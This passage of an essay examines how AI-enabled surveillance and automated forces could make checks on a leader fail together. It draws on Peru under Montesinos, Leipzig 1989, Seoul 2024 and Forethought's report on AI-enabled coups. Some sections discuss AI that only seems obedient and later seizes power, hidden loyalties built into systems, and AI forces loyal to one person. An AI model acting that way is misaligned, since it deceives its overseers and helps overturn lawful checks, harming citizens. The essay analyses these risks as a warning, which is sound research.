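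The risk in any one country differs from the average. Switzerland is far safer than a democracy founded five years ago, and Nord and Lindberg report that 54 per cent of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994. Still, the calculation shows why the 98 per cent figure should not reassure us much.

Several checks can be far more reliable than one. Suppose a court, a legislature and an election each fail to stop a leader one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). This is the best case for Madison's design, in which mediocre checks together make a strong system.

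But the calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. Suppose that in one case in ten something disables all three at once, and that in the other nine cases each check fails independently one time in nine. Each check still fails one time in five overall, so its own record looks no worse. But all three now fail together about 10 per cent of the time, more than twelve times as often as if their failures were fully independent. Engineers call such a shared source of failure a common cause, and it is why a backup generator shouldn't sit in the same basement as the main one.

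Long before AI, a single cause could make several checks on a leader fail together. In El Salvador, one party used its legislative majority to remove judges and then the term limit. But a party has to win such a majority in an election, and everyone can see which party holds it.

A monitoring system under one leader's control could do similar damage in secret. Suppose it covers the messages, bank records and movements of judges, legislators and rivals. It might reveal that a judge has an undeclared debt, that a legislator is wavering over an inquiry, and that a rival has been talking to both of them. A leader once needed separate informants in the court, the legislature and the opposition to learn this, any of whom could fail him or change sides. Now he can threaten the judge, buy off the legislator and arrest the rival before any of them knows that the others are willing to act. Even if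 he finds nothing to use against them, they may stop talking to one another because they think he is listening.

We don't know how likely institutions are to fail against a leader who controls powerful AI, and we can't work it out from historical failure rates. Those rates come from leaders who relied on people for surveillance and usually had incomplete information. If AI made the checks on a leader fail together more often, the old rates could badly understate the danger, even if no single check had become much weaker.

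A shared system could also give the leader's opponents a shared grievance. In Mauritius, one of Africa's oldest democracies, the government was caught wiretapping after years of censoring the media and harassing journalists. V-Dem had classed the country as a borderline autocracy by 2023. The government lost the 2024 election anyway, and Mauritius was a democracy again in 2025.

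## Watching and buying the people around the leader

Rulers spied on their ministers and generals long before computers existed, because these are the people best placed to remove them. Rulers also bought their loyalty with money, jobs and favours. Both methods have protected many rulers, but spying and coup-proofing often make a ruler's army and government less capable. Better monitoring could reduce that damage.

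### Rival armies and rival spies

Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, the year Hafez al-Asad took power. He was still president when Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, examined how he, Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Saudi royal family had stayed in power.

All three regimes gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities. They built a second army to balance the regular one, and several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another. They also trained their regular officers well and funded all of this.

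However, the communities a ruler can trust are small. Asad's religious group, the Alawites, made up about 12 per cent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 Alawites in them for every 1,000 Syrians. A government fighting serious internal unrest may need 20 security personnel per 1,000 people. A ruler who hires only people born into a community he trusts therefore soon runs out of recruits, and he can't be choosy about their ability.

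A second army weakens a country's defences. In 1973 Syria gave many of its new Soviet tanks to units that guarded the regime, and older tanks to the divisions that opened the attack on Israel. The units guarding the regime joined the battle later, in worse conditions, and one seems to have lost much of its tank force in a single attack. The Iraqi army's chief of staff said the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

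The second army can also threaten the leader. When Asad fell ill in 1983, he began to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded four brigades in Damascus, wanted to replace him. Asad brought loyal units into the capital, and the two sides faced each other for weeks before Rifaat backed down.

Security agencies present the same problem. In 1973, Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly took power in a coup. The regime then created several agencies with overlapping duties and kept reshuffling them. Quinlivan compares the result to a market with many sellers of security and one buyer. An agency that hides a plot has to worry that another will report it, but overlapping agencies also duplicate work. Frequent rotation stops officials from building a following, though it also moves them on just as they have learned the job.

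Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that dividing the agencies has another drawback. Fragmented services drawn from a narrow part of society struggle to gather the intelligence needed to identify real opponents, and their agents have reasons to escalate violence. A unified service with members from across society gathers better intelligence but is better placed to overthrow the ruler. In an interview with the Weatherhead East Asian Institute, Greitens used this difference to explain why violence fell in Taiwan during the 1950s and rose steadily in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos.

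Software might spare a ruler this choice. If every agency had to feed its reports into one system that only his office could search, he could see all their intelligence together without merging them into one service. But an agency that knows how the system works could withhold reports or fill it with false ones. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book, Joseph Wright objected that security services anticipate a dictator's attempts to constrain them and react.

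Researchers disagree about how well coup-proofing protects rulers. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, cites several studies which find that it makes coups less likely. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that it gives rulers more time but that their risk of falling to a coup remains high. These findings could both be right, because a small yearly risk adds up over a long rule. A ruler who faces a 5 per cent risk each year has about a 40 per cent chance of falling to a coup within ten years. If coup-proofing cuts the yearly risk to 2 per cent, his chance over thirty years is about 45 per cent.

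### Why able subordinates are dangerous

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built the first formal model of what political scientists call the loyalty-competence trade-off. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, a ruler chooses a chief minister, or vizier, whom plotters may try to win over. An able vizier is useful because he can tell a serious threat from a hopeless one. But that skill also lets him judge when it is safe to change sides, so an insecure ruler may prefer someone mediocre.

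Suppose a plotter offers the vizier a reward worth 10, a failed betrayal would lose him 20, and half of all plots would succeed with his help. A dull vizier can't tell which half, so betrayal is worth −5 to him on average and he stays loyal. An able vizier can tell, so he turns down the plots that would fail and gains 10 by joining one that would succeed.

If the ruler gets software that exposes 40 per cent of betrayals in time to stop them, even a promising plot is worth −2 to the able vizier (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), so he stays loyal too. In this example, the ruler can safely appoint the ablest person available once he catches more than one betrayal in three. If the plotter could offer 60 instead of 10, the ruler would have to catch more than three in four.

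The software also has to avoid implicating loyal viziers. Suppose it exposes 40 per cent of traitors but also leads the ruler to punish 20 per cent of loyal viziers by mistake. Loyalty is then worth −4 to the vizier and joining a promising plot is worth −2, so he is better off betraying the ruler. A leader who acts on false positives could therefore make loyal subordinates disloyal.

Quinlivan noticed a similar effect among soldiers. Well-trained officers know how many units they would need to defeat the ruler's second army. Involving more units requires more messages between conspirators, which increases the chance of discovery. Training therefore makes officers less likely to attempt a coup when they can see that it would fail, although it also makes them more dangerous to the ruler when a coup could work.

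The model is deliberately simple. One of its creators called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), and said such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often useless for precise forecasts. The model also assumes that the ruler has a vizier and that the threat comes from someone else. In the newer model by Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, the vizier himself may seize power, and the ruler may choose not to have one.

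Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* illustrates the results with three rulers. Idi Amin had no regular deputy. Stalin chose Vyacheslav Molotov, who was capable, but less so than Trotsky. Kemal Atatürk was able enough to rely on the gifted İsmet İnönü, a case Gehlbach considers exceptional. In this theory, rulers avoid the most capable deputies because it costs too much to keep them in line. Cheap and accurate monitoring would lower that cost, and a ruler like Stalin might then be able to appoint a deputy like Trotsky.

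Regimes that promote mediocre people make mistakes and lose wars, which is one of the hidden protections against autocracy. A leader who could keep talented people and still trust them would remove that protection. His government would perform better, and his opponents would have fewer failures to exploit.

### The price list in Peru

Economists rarely learn what a ruler pays to control his courts, legislature and press. Peru is an exception because the man who made the payments kept records.

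Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 as a political novice with no organised party. He made Vladimiro Montesinos his adviser and de facto head of the national intelligence service. The army had expelled Montesinos years earlier on charges of selling secrets to the United States, and he had since worked as a lawyer for drug dealers. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used Montesinos's receipts, contracts and videotapes to reconstruct what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori a third term.

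| Who took the money | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest payments | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly guesswork, because McMillan and Zoido lacked figures for 26 judges who reportedly took bribes. But the gap is so wide that better figures would hardly close it. The largest television channel alone received about five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined.

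Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bought twelve opposition members to change parties, and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. Those who switched signed a receipt, a request to join Fujimori's party and a promise on their honour. Montesinos also paid members of Fujimori's own government. Federico Salas, Fujimori's last prime minister, confessed to taking $30,000 a month.

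Judges were easy to pressure because a 1995 reform had created "provisional" judges whom the government could dismiss. By 1997 they made up 73 per cent of the judiciary. Montesinos could steer some sensitive cases to friendly judges in the lower courts, and in the Supreme Court he needed only three votes out of five.

His contract with Channel 2 gave him control of its news for $500,000 a month. He could review each day's programmes before they aired, and the channel could not mention any candidate for president or Congress without his written approval. No court would have enforced such a contract, so he paid monthly to give the channel a reason to keep cooperating. Each side could also ruin the other by exposing the deal.

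Montesinos also tapped the phones of allies and enemies. In his office, 25 screens showed live pictures from hidden cameras in places including the presidential palace, Congress and the courts. His agents filmed people in a brothel so he could blackmail them. His staff transcribed the news around the clock to check that the channels were keeping their side of the bargain. Speech recognition and a language model could now do this transcribing and checking for every station in a country at little expense.

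### Why television cost the most

Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have persuaded them. McMillan and Zoido accept that this explains some of the gap, but point out that the channels were deep in debt, which should have made their owners easier to bribe.

They put more weight on bargaining power. Montesinos could replace a judge or legislator who asked for too much, since he needed only a majority and had plenty of candidates. But he needed every popular television channel, because any one left out of the deal could broadcast what the others were hiding. Each owner could hold out for a large payment as a result.

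The other reason is that television could get the public involved. Viewers learned what the government had done and knew that millions of others had seen the same thing. In Weingast's account, citizens need this shared knowledge to defend a constitution together. McMillan and Zoido conclude that the news media were the strongest check on the government.

The sizes of the bribes show only which people were hardest to replace. Judges took smaller bribes partly because the government had already made their jobs insecure. Their rulings still mattered a great deal. Judges on the national elections board let Fujimori run for a third term despite the constitution.

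McMillan and Zoido agree that the checks support one another. They also suggest that controlling the courts would have been worth nothing to Montesinos without the media, which seems too strong because a court helped him gain control of a television channel. In 1997 Channel 2, majority-owned by Baruch Ivcher, reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship, and the law did not allow a foreigner to own a channel. A compliant judge then handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months before he lost his citizenship.

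Silencing Ivcher also provoked a political backlash. Protesters filled the streets of Lima, Peru's bishops objected, and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning the government's interference with the press. This backlash helps explain why Montesinos usually preferred bribery.

### One video

Montesinos bribed every television channel except Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a newspaper whose owners valued its reputation highly. He had dismissed the newspaper too, because it printed only 80,000 copies.

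On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a videotape at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to change sides. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N showed the tape repeatedly. The other channels then stopped obeying him, perhaps because too many people already knew about the tape. Kouri claimed on television that the money was a personal loan, which probably spread the story further.

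The regime collapsed three and a half months after Fujimori's re-election. Montesinos fled, and police later arrested him in Venezuela. Fujimori went to Japan and resigned by fax. More than 1,400 people faced criminal charges over their part in the network.

Montesinos had made the tapes to protect himself. They proved that the people he bribed were guilty, so none of them could safely turn against him. They also gave him the means to destroy Fujimori, so the president had come to depend on the man who did his spying and could not dismiss him. When Fujimori threatened to dismiss him after the broadcast, Montesinos replied that he could "set the prairie on fire."

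The Peruvian system failed because one person leaked videotaped evidence and one broadcaster would not cooperate. Better technology might have saved it. A system that logged every copy of every file could have caught whoever took the tape, although nobody knows how it left the office. Cheap monitoring would also have made it worthwhile to watch, threaten or discredit the small outlets that Montesinos ignored. But a digital archive is easier to copy than a room full of videotapes, and monitoring could not have made the owners of *El Comercio* willing to sell.

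### Software that reads officials' messages

Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (April 2025) alleged that the Trump administration was using AI to look for disloyalty among officials. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that officials had informed some government employees of AI surveillance at one or more federal agencies. They also said Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency had told managers that Elon Musk's DOGE team was introducing AI to monitor workers and look for language hostile to Trump or Musk.

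An EPA spokesperson told The Daily Beast (*Musk's DOGE Goons Accused of Using Secret Weapon to Sniff Out Disloyal*) that the report was "categorically false" and that the agency was not monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings or calendar entries. The spokesperson did not mention emails or chat messages. In another statement, which Common Dreams quoted, the agency said it was not using AI as it made personnel decisions with DOGE, but it did not directly address whether it was using AI to spy on employees.

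*The Guardian* quoted an anonymous employee who described a meeting at which EPA managers said that DOGE was scanning communications for hostile statements. This is some evidence that managers gave such a warning, but it does not establish that any software was running. According to Silicon UK, Reuters also heard that DOGE had used Grok, Musk's chatbot, heavily, but could not establish how. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to requests for comment. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, opened an investigation into alleged monitoring at the EPA and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

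Such a warning could change behaviour even if the software did not exist. An official who believes that a machine reads his messages may stop asking colleagues whether an order is legal. A search for hostile language would also be a poor test of whether officials do their jobs, because it measures personal loyalty to the president, while federal employees swear an oath to the Constitution. It could flag a civil servant who grumbles about the president but carries out every lawful instruction, and miss a flatterer who takes bribes.

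### Officials who switch the system off

Officials do not always accept being watched. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported that some Chinese local governments had switched off an AI system that detected corrupt officials. The most obvious reason is that officials felt threatened by how well it worked, but they may also have abandoned it because it made too many mistakes or because nobody could explain its accusations. One newspaper report is not enough to establish which reason mattered most.

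If local officials did block the system to protect themselves, the case shows that even a powerful one-party state may struggle to watch its own elites. Corruption can be so common that a system that detects it threatens a large share of officials at once. That gives them a shared reason to resist, which the people Montesinos bribed one at a time did not have. Such resistance limits surveillance, but it protects corrupt officials as well as honest ones who fear a purge.

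A leader could avoid provoking this resistance by watching officials in secret and using what he finds selectively. He may not want to end corruption anyway, because officials who profit from it have a reason to keep him in power. Quinlivan describes how Syrian security officials made money from smuggling, and how occasional reform campaigns seemed designed only to keep it within limits. A leader who tolerates corruption for this reason would find an accurate file on every official more useful than putting them on trial.

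Local officials can block a system when they control the records and computers it needs, but this would be much harder if a national leader could take the data directly from banks and phone companies. Centralising the data would give whoever ran the system access to everyone's secrets, including the leader's, much as Kzar and Montesinos had. For now, the leader would have to trust that person or divide the job among people who are rivals of each other. A powerful AI loyal only to him could do the job without becoming a rival to him.

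## Soldiers and officials who refuse, and machines that may not

A ruler who knows exactly who opposes him still needs people to arrest them. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik, 2012) quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion."

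An order to clear a public square goes from the leader to a minister, a general and several colonels before it reaches the soldiers who would use force. Any of them can refuse outright, but an officer has safer options, such as asking for the order in writing, stalling, warning the intended victims or telling a reporter. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025), a study of officials expected to carry out repression, gives several reasons why they might defy orders. Some disagree with the regime or have to answer to local people. Others know more than the leader about a protest and may hold back because they can see that the tactics available to them won't stop it.

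### What rulers fear from their own enforcers

Moral hazard arises when someone hired to do a job can use the position for his own benefit at his employer's expense. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models a ruler who relies on a security agency to stop opponents before they can organise. In the paper's appendix, the agency chooses how much effort to divert from protecting him and how to split that effort between politics and corruption. Politics here means using influence to gain at the ruler's expense. Corruption means making money in ways that don't affect the ruler's own gains from power, such as extorting shopkeepers.

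In Dragu and Przeworski's model, a ruler is more likely to stay in power, and both he and his security agency are better off, when the agency is tempted only by politics and not also by corruption, even though corruption looks less harmful to him. They conclude that opportunities for corruption undermine authoritarian rule by distorting the incentives of the people who are supposed to prevent threats. This suggests a drawback to the Syrian practice of letting security officials profit from smuggling, since officers busy with smuggling have less time to look for plotters.

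Svolik argues in *Contracting on Violence* that only the military can defeat a mass, organised and potentially violent opposition, so a ruler who needs it for repression becomes vulnerable to it. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) use a formal model in *Strength in Numbers?* to show that higher security spending can go with weaker repression when corruption and similar problems in the security services get worse.

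Machines would therefore appeal to a ruler even if no soldier had ever refused to shoot. A drone cannot run a smuggling business or install a general as president unless someone directs it to. The people who direct drones could still do both, but the ruler might have far fewer people to watch.

### When security forces step aside

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns did much better when members of the security forces defected. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that soldiers find it harder to justify force against unarmed people, and that a large and varied crowd is more likely to include people the soldiers know.

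Some of the link between defections and successful campaigns probably exists because soldiers have good reason to desert a government that already looks finished. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded less often since 2010. Still, it is hard to find a mass movement that won while the army and police remained willing to use all their force against it.

### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

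In the autumn of 1989, people in the East German city of Leipzig gathered on Monday evenings for prayers at St Nicholas Church and then marched through the centre. The government had publicly defended China's killing of protesters in Beijing that June. On 6 October a Leipzig newspaper printed a letter from a commander of the workers' militia, who promised to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. The next day, the country's fortieth anniversary, police beat and arrested demonstrators in Berlin and other cities.

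The authorities assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen for the march on 9 October, and rumours spread that hospitals were preparing for casualties. About 70,000 people came anyway, several times as many as the week before. That afternoon six local figures, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three secretaries of the ruling party's district branch, agreed on an appeal for calm and dialogue. The secretaries had no permission from Berlin to sign it. The city's loudspeakers broadcast Masur reading the appeal.

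Helmut Hackenberg, the party's acting chief in the district, called Egon Krenz, who oversaw security in the national leadership, and asked what to do. Krenz said he would call back. With the crowd already moving and no answer from Berlin, Hackenberg and the local police chief told their forces to pull back and defend only themselves and key buildings. By the time Krenz called back to approve, the danger had largely passed. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

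Nobody in command mutinied that night. The leaders in Berlin had demanded that the protests stop, but historians have found no written order to shoot. Hackenberg wanted a superior to take responsibility for any massacre, and none did. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew a great deal about the protesters but could not clear the street with information alone.

Automated forces might not pause in this way. Someone would have to decide in advance what the machines do when a crowd ignores an order to disperse and no further instructions come. If they were set to wait, the delay would protect the crowd much as Hackenberg's phone call did. Had machines set to proceed been used that night, Krenz would have had to call back in time to prevent the violence.

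### Seoul, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television late in the evening of 3 December 2024. His decree effectively banned all political activity. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), he sent troops to bar entry to the National Assembly, where the opposition was obstructing his agenda. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demanded it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could reach the chamber and vote.

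Much of the resistance inside the army consisted of delay. An officer at the command responsible for the capital's airspace held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes, refusing to clear them because nobody would tell him their purpose. Lawmakers climbed the fences while their aides piled furniture against the doors. Soldiers broke windows and entered the building but did not storm the chamber. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, later testified that Yoon had told him by telephone to get the lawmakers out, and that he had not done so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital's defence command testified that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements to stop before they crossed the river. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers.

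At about one in the morning, 190 Assembly members voted unanimously against martial law, and the cabinet lifted it a few hours later. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. The court attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. Amnesty International's *South Korea* (2026) credited independent courts and citizen resistance but not the soldiers. If the soldiers had not hesitated, the Assembly might not have voted.

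Other people did obey Yoon. In January 2025 his security service blocked investigators who came to arrest him. Fox News reported that judges later said he had used the service "like a private army." When the investigators returned twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside. Prosecutors said Yoon had also ordered drones into North Korea in October 2024 to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law. The people who flew the drones may not have known what they were for, and an order is easier to obey when each person sees only a small, ordinary-looking part of it.

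The courts have punished Yoon and several of those who helped him:

| Case | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, February 2026; appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Bypassing cabinet deliberation, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years, upheld by the Supreme Court in July 2026 |
| Drone flights over Pyongyang | 30 years, cut to 23 on appeal on 4 December 2026 |

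Yoon maintains that the decree was a lawful use of his powers. Prosecutors want the appeal court to impose the death penalty, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, although South Korea has executed nobody since 1997. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reported that the former head of military counterintelligence also received ten years in the drone case. In October 2026 an appeal court upheld the former justice minister's conviction for taking part in the insurrection. The court reasoned that a man with his career must have known the decree was unconstitutional, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). Courts had also given the former prime minister 15 years and the former defence minister 30.

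These prison sentences give the next Korean general a strong reason to hesitate, but if software carried out the orders, the threat of prison could deter only the leader and the people who built, configured or supervised the software. Even without such software, Yoon tried to reduce the number of people who could object. ICTJ's *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026) describes how he denied cabinet ministers their right to deliberate before he acted.

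### How many people have to comply

An order that needs fewer units to carry it out is less likely to be refused, even if the soldiers are just as reluctant. Suppose an order needs 20 units, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. All 20 comply only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). If new equipment lets two units do the same work, both comply 81 per cent of the time (0.9^2).

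Real units do not decide independently, however. They hear the same broadcasts and serve under the same generals, and each wants to know what the others will do. In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who dislike the coup may go along with it.

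How this affects a leader's chances depends on whether he can manage without some of his units. The table compares independent decisions with the opposite extreme, in which all the units refuse together one time in ten and otherwise all comply.

| What the leader needs | Chance of success if units decide independently | Chance of success if units all act alike |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 units | 12% | 90% |
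| Any 15 of the 20 | 99% | 90% |
| Both of two units | 81% | 90% |

A few scattered refusals will rarely stop a leader who has other units to send. He has more to fear from a refusal that spreads, as it might have in Leipzig in 1989 if one commander had opened fire and another had publicly protected the crowd. Twenty drone squadrons running the same AI model would probably all obey an illegal order or all reject it, so dividing the drones into twenty squadrons would add little protection.

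### The case that AI removes the check

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could let a leader stage a coup without persuading any soldiers to join him. He would not need to earn and keep people's loyalty if developers built an AI workforce to be loyal to him alone from the start.

The argument assumes AI far more capable than anything available when the report appeared in April 2025. This AI would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking. It could also do physical work, including controlling robots that fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. The report forecasts that by 2030 companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of human-level systems, if these become as efficient as the human brain. It also cites a rough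 estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and might one day cost less than $1.

Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure to make AI follow the law, especially in the army, and do not think it will be slavishly loyal by default. But a head of state who formally commands the armed forces could reasonably argue that military systems should obey him. Designers may also struggle to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of their scenarios, a country in a tense rivalry hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

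The leader would not need to automate the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Davidson told Filan that the loyalty of 10 per cent of AI forces could be enough for a plotter if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Inaction may therefore not be a safe default. The troops' inaction made people safer in Leipzig and Seoul because no other force was ready to act in their place.

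The leader would also need less cooperation to stay in power. Davidson points to a military government in Ghana that gave way to more democratic rule because of widespread discontent. If AI and robots could replace civil servants and workers, a leader could outlast a general strike and later discard the supporters who had helped him.

The report's account of how a leader would get such an army is too brief. Generals, procurement officials and legislators would have to approve machines that made their own refusal irrelevant, so they would have to cooperate at least once before the leader could do without them. But they may never see a moment that looks like a coup, and signing a contract for robots is much easier than firing on a crowd, especially if a rival country is buying them too.

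### The president's preferences in every office

Rozenshtein describes a related change in civilian government that wouldn't require robots or superhuman AI. He estimates that even a president who loves policy detail can follow only 20 or 30 issues closely, leaving officials to decide the rest. The model that could check officials' memos against the president's speeches and orders could also supply a presidential "opinion" on those remaining issues. It might compare a wetlands rule with his energy policy, or a decision on rural broadband with his remarks about infrastructure. Staff could keep the model accurate by checking a sample of its decisions with the president.

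Some people would welcome this. The unitary executive theory holds that the president must control the whole executive branch, and the Supreme Court, in line with that theory, has stressed that the president answers to voters nationwide. Rozenshtein asks why, if that is right, every agency decision shouldn't reflect the president's preferences. He thinks this takes the theory to an absurd conclusion, and that professional independence and dissent inside the bureaucracy help protect the country from tyranny.

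Officials sometimes obstruct policies that people voted for, but a system that prevented this would be equally effective at stopping them from obstructing a president who wanted an agency to investigate his opponents. It would also alert him to disagreement early, so an official who could once have quietly stalled a bad idea in a committee would have to oppose it openly or comply.

Rozenshtein probably overstates how much control this would give the president himself. The president may have no view on organic labelling, so the "opinion" the model gave would be a guess, and whoever chose the training data would influence thousands of decisions in his name. Officials would also learn to write memos that the model approves, much as they already use a president's slogans to defend their own projects. To catch that, someone would have to compare the memos with what the agency did.

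### Builders, disobedient machines and rivals

The chip suppliers, engineers and mechanics behind an automated army could go on strike or sabotage the machines. Forethought replies that sufficiently advanced AI could take over these jobs too, eventually designing and manufacturing weapons with no human involvement. As long as the robots need human mechanics, those mechanics can refuse to work. But a leader may need them for only a few days to carry out a coup, and a shortage of spare parts matters less in such a short crisis.

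The AI might also disobey the leader. AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals its designers did not intend. Davidson told Filan that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army. But if the AI only seemed obedient, he might use it to stage a coup and later lose power to it. The report makes the same point and concludes that the danger of a coup does not depend on whether engineers solve alignment. The argument is fair, but it implies that visible unreliability would protect the public for a time. It also implies that research that makes AI reliably obedient could make a coup more tempting, unless the AI is also built to refuse unlawful orders.

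Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same AI capabilities. But it expects access to narrow as development costs rise, as AI speeds up its own development and as governments centralise projects for security reasons. Inside a project, executives or senior officials might get capabilities that they deny to their staff. Davidson adds that a president whose robots already obey him would hardly need a brilliant strategist. An opposition party could use an excellent AI model to draft a better lawsuit, but the model would not stop robots sent to parliament.

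The report's argument is strongest when all its conditions hold at once: capable machines, wide deployment and a command structure that favours one person. The report includes no estimate of how likely that is. Developers might also build hidden loyalties into a system without the government's knowledge, which would add another route that does not depend on the head of state.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

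No government had publicly replaced its infantry or riot police with autonomous machines by late 2026. In his October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein cited an AI-controlled F-16 that had fought human pilots in mock dogfights, $800 million in Pentagon AI contracts awarded that July, and detailed Pentagon procedures for developing autonomous lethal weapons. These suggest that the military expects to rely more on AI. Forethought noted in 2025 that military AI was designed to follow instructions, while human operators remained responsible for the legality of those instructions.

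Automation had gone further in office work. Rozenshtein reported that the number of federal uses of generative AI had grown ninefold in a year, and that the FBI used algorithms to assess the threat level and credibility of thousands of calls to its tip line each day. Such software sorts information and drafts documents, while people still sign the orders. But an official who reads only the cases that software selects has fewer chances to notice a bad case.

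The night in Seoul suggests which human refusals automation might remove first. Ordinary software could clear a helicopter flight on the defence minister's authority, with no officer asking what the flight is for. Replacing the soldiers sent to remove lawmakers from a barricaded chamber would require robots that can break through furniture, tell a legislator from an aide and hold back a crowd, and no army is known to have them. But the delay in clearing the helicopters also mattered, because it gave lawmakers more time to reach the building before the soldiers.

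## Surveillance of the public and the survival of rulers

A ruler who knew in advance which citizens were going to organise against him could arrest or frighten a few of them while they were still looking for allies. Crowds might then never form, and he would seldom have to ask soldiers to disperse them. East Germany tried to stop opposition early with informers and paper files, and China is trying to do so with databases and cameras. These methods made it easier for both governments to identify opponents, but a government that can identify its opponents can still fall.

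### How the Stasi worked

East Germany's communist government founded the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, in February 1950. According to the Stasi Records Archive, by 1988 the ministry had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or informers. In a country of 16 million, that was one full-time employee for every 176 people, or about one in 57 people counting informers. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported the research behind the informer figure, which replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000. The research also found that 620,000 people had worked undercover for the Stasi at some point.

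Most informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. Stasi officers met them in private and wrote up what they said. These reports went into files alongside opened letters and summaries of tapped phone calls. One card index listed people's real names and another listed case numbers, so a clerk with access to only one could not identify the informers. The Stasi Records Archive now holds 111 kilometres of material, including cards from about 5,700 indexes.

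The Stasi used the files to help decide who could study, travel or get a promotion. It also used them to break up opposition groups. A 1976 directive described a method called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. Officers spread rumours about a person, arranged for him to fail at work, or made members of a group suspect one another. This broke up the group without a trial that might have embarrassed the government abroad, and the group's members often couldn't tell that the state was responsible.

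After the uprising of June 1953, East Germany had no comparable revolt for 36 years. The Stasi, its secret police, was probably only part of the reason. Soviet tanks had crushed the uprising, and Soviet troops stayed in the country. The government also stopped most people from leaving when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Roughly 2.7 million people, about a fifth of the population, had left since 1949, but afterwards only about 0.1 per cent left each year. People who could neither leave nor expect to defeat the Soviet army had good reason to keep quiet, even if no one was informing on them.

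### What the Stasi knew in 1989

On 1 June 1989 the Stasi reported that there were about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, and it considered about 60 of these members the hard core. At the end of August Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like the one in 1953 was about to break out. One assured him that it was not, because the Stasi was there to prevent it. In September the Stasi reported on why so many people wanted to emigrate, and listed shortages and travel restrictions among the causes.

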